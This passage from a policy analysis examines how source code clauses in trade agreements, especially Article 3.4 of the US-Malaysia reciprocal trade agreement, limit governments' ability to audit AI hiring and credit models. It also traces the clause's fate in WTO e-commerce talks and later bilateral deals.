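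Malaysia's best defence is paragraph 2(e), which lets a regulatory body demand source code, or an algorithm expressed in it, "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding". Malaysia could argue that each audit examines one specific product and that inspections are often routine. The United States would answer that "specific" must exclude something, because if a standing demand on every seller counted as a specific examination, the exception would permit the kind of market-entry condition that paragraph 1 forbids. The American reading seems better, so the law would probably breach the agreement. Malaysia might have more success with a law under which the regulator selects particular products for inspection and gives reasons each time.

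The main text has few other provisions that a government could rely on. It lacks the general exceptions found in most trade agreements. A footnote affirms Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, but it belongs to a different article, on discrimination against US digital services. Article 7.1 recognises both sides' rights under WTO agreements, including rights to pursue public policy objectives, but contains no statement that those rights excuse a breach of Article 3.4.

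Now suppose there is no general law, and a rejected applicant complains that one American program scores women lower than men. The regulator opens an inquiry and orders the company to produce the code in confidence. Paragraph 2(e) covers this almost word for word. But if the program relies on a trained model, the regulator will also want the weights and probably the training data. The ban extends to "other proprietary knowledge", which could well include weights that a company keeps secret, while the exception for regulators names only source code and algorithms expressed in that source code. Read literally, the exception would allow the regulator to demand the code that runs the model but not the weights that produce the scores.

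Malaysia could reply that an order made during an inquiry is not a condition for doing business, so the ban never applies. That reading is plausible, but it would leave paragraph 2(e) with little purpose, a result lawyers usually try to avoid. The mismatch may come from copying. The exception closely follows the USMCA's, down to the phrase "a person of another Party", which suits a treaty among three countries better than one between two. In the USMCA, the ban and the exception cover the same things. Here the negotiators attached the old exception to a wider ban, which supports Third World Network's worry that exceptions lag behind what regulators need.

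Paragraph 2(d) exempts government procurement from the whole article, so a Malaysian ministry that buys hiring software can insist on seeing its code, weights and data. Jones and colleagues identify two limits to such exemptions in other agreements, and both would probably matter here. A private contractor that delivers a public service may buy the software instead of the ministry, and the model may come from a supplier with whom the ministry has no contract.

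A bank's credit model would come under paragraph 2(f), which exempts measures taken for prudential reasons. A footnote says these include the safety and soundness of individual financial firms. If the central bank worries that an American company's model underestimates defaults, it can require every bank that uses the model to submit the code and weights before relying on it, even without a specific investigation. The exemption applies less clearly if the concern is that the model turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group. The footnote's list of reasons is not exhaustive, but unfair lending does not usually threaten a bank's solvency. Whether the exemption clearly covers an audit could therefore depend on the reason the government gives for it.

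No tribunal would settle any of these questions. Under Article 7.4, a party that believes the other has broken the agreement may review its terms and "take action in accordance with applicable domestic law". It should first seek consultations "when practicable". For the United States, action could mean higher tariffs, since under the same article nothing in the agreement prevents them. Malaysia could not get a ruling, favourable or adverse, on the word "specific". In practice, the interpretation of the government whose tariffs do more harm may prevail, so a Malaysian ministry would have good reason to draft its audit law cautiously.

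### Keep, redraft or remove the clause

Defenders of source code clauses can find support in much of this. The EU has one of the most ambitious AI laws, yet its authorities must request source code case by case and give reasons, much as the USMCA's exception would require. Fairness audits depend mainly on outputs and data. When auditors need to look inside a model, they usually learn more from its activations and weights than from its code, and most clauses mention neither. Regulators can often get the code too if they have a complaint, a public contract or the backing of a worried central bank.

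This defence is weaker for inspections before any harm has occurred. Tech Policy Press' *How India's New Free Trade Agreement With the EU Limits AI Governance* makes that objection to the India-EU agreement, calling its exceptions largely reactive. The defence also assumes that exceptions are easy to use. *EU adopts Digital Trade Agreement with Singapore despite warnings*, from the European digital rights network EDRi, argues that the exceptions in that agreement still have to pass trade law's proportionality tests, which could make oversight difficult.

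ERIA nevertheless treats the EU-Singapore text as an advance, because it expressly allows regulators to see code both before and after a product goes on sale. For the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) is negotiating, ERIA recommends keeping the ban on demanding code as a condition of market access but giving regulators and courts access, with safeguards such as on-site inspection or escrow, where a third party holds the code. It also recommends clarifying how the rules treat algorithms and public procurement, and urges governments to build their capacity to enforce the law. Malaysia's hiring law would probably be allowed under such a clause, at least if hiring software counts as high-risk.

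Jones and colleagues would rather remove the clause and strengthen the trade secret articles already in many trade agreements. The strengthened articles would forbid obtaining, disclosing or using code in ways "contrary to honest commercial practices", and would state that they do not restrict regulation. Malaysia could then audit all hiring software before sale, and a company whose code reached a rival could sue. They acknowledge that this has the same weakness as TRIPS, because the company would depend on foreign courts. Removing the clause without strengthening those articles would give regulators the same freedom but companies less protection, although TRIPS would still apply.

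If a government insists on keeping the clause, Jones and colleagues propose more extensive changes than ERIA does. They would define source code narrowly, exclude APIs, and cover audits carried out "by or on behalf of" a regulator, so that private auditors could do the work. They would also provide for workers, consumers and researchers who need information about a system outside court. They suggest a broad exception for regulation, modelled on the EU-New Zealand agreement, which lets each side adopt the measures "it deems appropriate" to protect personal data. With that wording, governments would not have to rewrite the exceptions whenever the technology changes. It would also make the ban much easier to evade, since a government that wanted code for a local rival could present its demand as regulation.

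ERIA's narrower approach keeps more of the protection companies want, but a list of permitted purposes can still omit something that auditors turn out to need. Neither set of proposals includes model weights in its suggested wording. A modest fix to the US-Malaysia agreement would be to let regulators demand anything that paragraph 1 protects and to delete the word "specific". Malaysia can request such a change under Article 7.3, and the United States would have to consider it in good faith but would not have to agree.

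## Which governments have accepted or dropped these clauses?

The source code clause has failed at the WTO but still appears in bilateral treaties. The Joint Statement Initiative (JSI), the e-commerce talks among some WTO members, ended without the clause after the United States withdrew support for its own proposal in 2023. In 2025 the United States included the clause in an agreement with Malaysia, which Malaysia has signed but apparently not ratified.

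### How the clause fell out of the WTO talks

When the talks opened in January 2019, the United States said it would accept only an ambitious agreement. Kanth recalled in 2024 that this meant strong rules on cross-border data flows, server location and source code. Australia, Japan and Singapore led the negotiations.

On 24 October 2023 the United States withdrew its support for its own proposals on all three subjects. The US Trade Representative explained that many countries were "examining their approaches to data and source code", and that the United States wanted to leave "enough policy space for those debates to unfold". James quotes the statement in an article for CEPR, the Center for Economic and Policy Research in Washington, where she works. (It is a different body from the publisher of the 2021 primer on source code, which has the same initials.)

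The United States said in its statement that it had not made up its mind about the clauses and did not want a treaty to decide the matter first. It did not call them harmful. Other members kept supporting versions of the proposals, and James warned that the American position could change again.

Without American support, the negotiations on source code stopped. The three organisers left the subject out of the draft they circulated in March 2024, although the members had never voted the clause down. The organisers said in a covering note that the draft reflected their judgement of where consensus was most likely. They said this did not mean any proposal had been dropped, since a compilation from November 2023 still recorded them all.

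Kanth's unnamed sources said the sponsors were trying to make the agreement acceptable to the United States, China and the EU. Most complaints about forced technology transfer concern China, which has avoided the clause elsewhere, so the JSI was probably supporters' best chance of binding China to it.

The organisers published what they called a stabilised text in July 2024, on behalf of 82 of the 91 participants. According to Digital Watch's *WTO Joint Initiative on e-commerce close to finalising negotiations*, the other nine, including the United States, Brazil, Indonesia and Türkiye, were still consulting at home. The text left out source code, and the organisers said only that participants would discuss the missing issues in future negotiations. The United States said the text fell short, but it cited the exception for essential security, not the omission of source code.

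An agreement among some members can enter the WTO's rulebook only if all 166 members consent, and several opposed the e-commerce agreement. On 28 March 2026, at the WTO's ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, some 66 countries announced that they would go ahead with it under interim arrangements. Kanth (2026), in *MC14: JSI plurilateral on e-commerce concludes without US participation*, reports that they will seek domestic approval while pressing for adoption by the WTO. The United States stayed out, objecting to the exceptions for security and personal data, among other things. China joined, along with Australia, Canada, the EU, Japan and the UK, according to Bot Populi, an online magazine on technology and development.

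The agreement still seems to have no source code rule. Kanth lists all 38 articles of an earlier version of the stabilised text, and none concerns source code. The part on openness, where such a rule would most naturally go, covers customs duties on electronic transmissions, open government data and access to the internet. Bot Populi cites the customs rule in the interim arrangements as Article 11, as it is in Kanth's list, which suggests that the participants kept the structure.

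A country that joins therefore takes on no new duty about source code, but its older duties remain. The EU and the UK are still bound by the clause in their trade agreement, and Australia, Canada and Japan by the one in the CPTPP. Several of the governments that signed an agreement in Yaoundé without the clause still want it in their other treaties.

### The American agreements with Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia

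The United States came back to source code through what it calls agreements on reciprocal trade, in which a partner lowers barriers to American goods and services in return for a reduced US tariff. President Trump signed the first two, with Malaysia and Cambodia, in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. By August 2026 there were ten for CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) to compare. (CCIA is a lobby group for the technology industry.)

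The United States changed its position partly because it had a new administration, and perhaps partly because of the form of the deal. A JSI rule would have limited what American regulators could demand, which was the worry in 2023. The ban in the Malaysian agreement binds only Malaysia, so it protects American companies without limiting American regulators.

Malaysia's agreement with the United States takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. The trade ministry told parliament in February 2026 that nothing would come into force before then, according to Bernama's *ART Will Only Come Into Force After Malaysia, US Exchange Notices* (2026).

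Later that month the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind many of Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. Malaysia had signed the agreement to reduce one of those tariffs. In March its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, declared the agreement void, The Star reported in *ART is 'null and void', Johari confirms after Supreme Court ruling* (2026). The Star's *Govt yet to receive official notice from US on ART status* (2026), published the same day, quotes him as saying that Washington had sent no official notice that it was.

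Malaysia does not seem to have withdrawn from the agreement, although some observers took his remark as a withdrawal. Stock's *Malaysia and the United States*, a post on a Griffith University blog, calls Malaysia the first country in the region to walk away formally from such a deal. But the court had ruled on the president's tariff powers, not on the agreement, which a country exits by giving written notice that takes effect after 180 days. Johari's later statements make no sense if Malaysia had given that notice. In June he was still discussing the pact in parliament (The Star, *Malaysia-US trade rises 10.1% despite unratified pact, Johari tells Parliament*, 2026). In July he promised to assess it properly and consult members of parliament before the government decided on ratification (The Star, *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari*, 2026).

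By November, Johari was relying on the agreement to oppose a further US tariff of up to 18 per cent on Malaysian goods, which the US Trade Representative had proposed over alleged excess production capacity. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that he wants to hold the United States to the 19 per cent in the agreement and has until the first quarter of 2027 to argue his case. Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026) reports that he told parliament on 1 December that the new tariff, added to an existing 10 per cent tariff over forced labour, could bring the total to 28 per cent.

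So the agreement is most likely still waiting for ratification, although Johari last addressed this explicitly in July. Until it takes effect, Malaysia could require sellers of hiring software to submit their code without breaching the agreement, though such a law might still breach the CPTPP. It is less clear whether Malaysia would risk it, since the United States may raise tariffs to as much as 25 per cent if it finds Malaysia's commitments under the agreement unsatisfactory, according to Malaysiakini. A ministry drafting an audit law this winter therefore has a reason to respect the source code clause even before ratification.

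Malaysia would also get less from ratifying than Johari suggests. The agreement leaves the United States free to add tariffs against practices it considers unfair, which is how it justifies the tariffs now in dispute. Malaysia would therefore be bound on source code without a firm US commitment to the 19 per cent tariff rate.

**Cambodia.** It is not yet clear whether Cambodia has accepted a clause restricting demands for source code. *Trade: US signs trade pacts with four ASEAN nations* (Kanth, 2025) summarises the American fact sheets, and the Cambodian one lists promises on data transfers, digital taxes and customs duties but not source code. This omission is only weak evidence against a clause, because the Malaysian list also leaves out source code and the Malaysian agreement has a clause. CCIA's comparison shows Cambodia's agreement taking effect as soon as the second government sends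 its notice.

Indonesia signed its agreement with the US in February 2026. According to Laksonomics' *Indonesia-US ART in Baby Language (Detailed)*, an informal explainer, Article 3.4 bars forced transfer of source code or technology as a condition of entering the market, except for specific needs of regulators and courts. Article 3.4 of Malaysia's agreement is similar.

The Indonesian government reacted more calmly than Johari did to the U.S. Supreme Court's tariff ruling. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Indonesia-United States Agreement Continues Despite U.S Supreme Court Ruling on Tariffs* quotes a senior minister as saying that the deal was still in process and that the government would consult parliament. He expected it to take effect within 60 days of signing, but it takes effect 90 days after both sides have certified that their procedures are complete. Indonesia had not certified this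 when the law firm DFDL reviewed the deal in *US Indonesia Trade Deal*, and ratification would normally go through Indonesia's House of Representatives.

### India's change of course

India's acceptance may matter more than any of these, because India refused to join the JSI and has long opposed writing digital trade rules there. Bot Populi reports that India's recent agreements with the EU and the UK both contain language against disclosing source code, though it does not give the wording. India and the UK signed their agreement in July 2025. India and the EU announced in January 2026 that they had concluded negotiations, but the EU cannot bring a trade agreement fully into force without the European Parliament's consent.

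James warned in 2023 that countries were coming under pressure to accept the same provisions bilaterally. In a bilateral negotiation, a government weighs the clause against everything else on offer, such as lower tariffs on its textiles. India could refuse the JSI without giving up much, because it didn't offer the kind of access to European markets that the EU and the UK did. The absence of a WTO rule therefore does little to protect a developing country that wants to keep the power to demand source code.

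### The ASEAN agreement

Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam accepted the CPTPP's ban on requiring source code, while RCEP commits the ASEAN members only to discussing the issue. The Digital Economy Framework Agreement could give them a common rule.

ASEAN ministers announced in October 2025 that they had substantially concluded the negotiations and planned to sign the agreement in 2026. They did not release the text with the announcement. ERIA's drafting advice records what one influential adviser wanted, and the governments may have agreed to something different.

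Article 3.3 of the American agreement with Malaysia would require Malaysia to consult Washington before signing any digital trade deal with a third country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The article does not define those interests. If it were in force, the United States could argue that they include protecting its companies' source code, and so press for a stricter clause in ASEAN's agreement without taking part in the talks. Malaysia would only have to consult. But Article 5.3 lets the United States terminate the American agreement and restore its original tariff if Malaysia concludes a free trade or preferential economic agreement that jeopardises the same interests and consultations fail.

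### Third World Network's part

James calls the American reversal of 2023 a major win for the groups in her network, Our World Is Not for Sale, which had campaigned against such rules since 2015. She does not name TWN. Her writing draws heavily on Reid Smith's briefings, so TWN's arguments did circulate among the campaigners, but this does not show that they influenced the US government. The Trade Representative's statement mentions debates over domestic policy but no campaign. If outside critics did change the government's position, American groups such as Public Citizen, which works in Washington and had opposed the clause since the original Trans-Pacific Partnership, were better placed to do so than TWN, which is based in Penang.

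TWN may have had more influence on developing countries. James reports that the African Group at the WTO rejected these proposals in December 2017, at the conference for which Reid Smith wrote her briefing on source code, and that most developing countries stayed out of the JSI. Nigeria, which did join, proposed exempting developing countries from the most contentious rules. These positions fit TWN's advice, but the governments also had their own reasons, such as keeping the option of taxing digital imports, and James does not say that any of them acted on a TWN briefing. The government of TWN's home country accepted the CPTPP clause and then signed the American one.

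Much of what TWN publishes on these negotiations is news rather than its own analysis. Its information service reissues Kanth's reports from SUNS, a trade bulletin. They are valuable for following the JSI because Kanth obtains restricted drafts and describes them article by article. But he relies on unnamed sources and is openly hostile to the talks.

Jane Kelsey, the law professor who co-wrote TWN's tax report, is cited in a 2026 article as criticising the Yaoundé announcement on procedural grounds. The 66 countries put their text on WTO letterhead and gave the WTO's Director-General the task of receiving notifications, which Kelsey says the Director-General has no mandate to do. She accuses New Zealand and the others of undermining the rules-based system they claim to defend. Her criticism is not about source code, because the campaign against that rule had already succeeded in the JSI.

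TWN seems to have paid less attention to source code in 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 it reissued an article on the American deals that covers tariffs, halal certification and rare earths, but not the source code clause in the agreement Malaysia had just signed. Kanth's March 2026 article mentions source code only as a subject that the Biden administration removed from the JSI.

TWN's own reporting on AI has moved to other questions. *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, July 2026) describes a joint statement by two coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, ahead of a UN meeting on AI in Geneva. The coalitions want publicly funded computing power for researchers in developing countries, a moratorium on AI systems that pose a high risk to human rights, and a binding treaty on corporate abuses. They also want rules on cross-border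 data flows to respect each country's development choices, which is the closest the article comes to trade policy. It doesn't mention source code or the trade agreements that restrict access to it, although the coalitions ask for AI that is "transparently developed" and Malaysia was then deciding whether to ratify one of those agreements.
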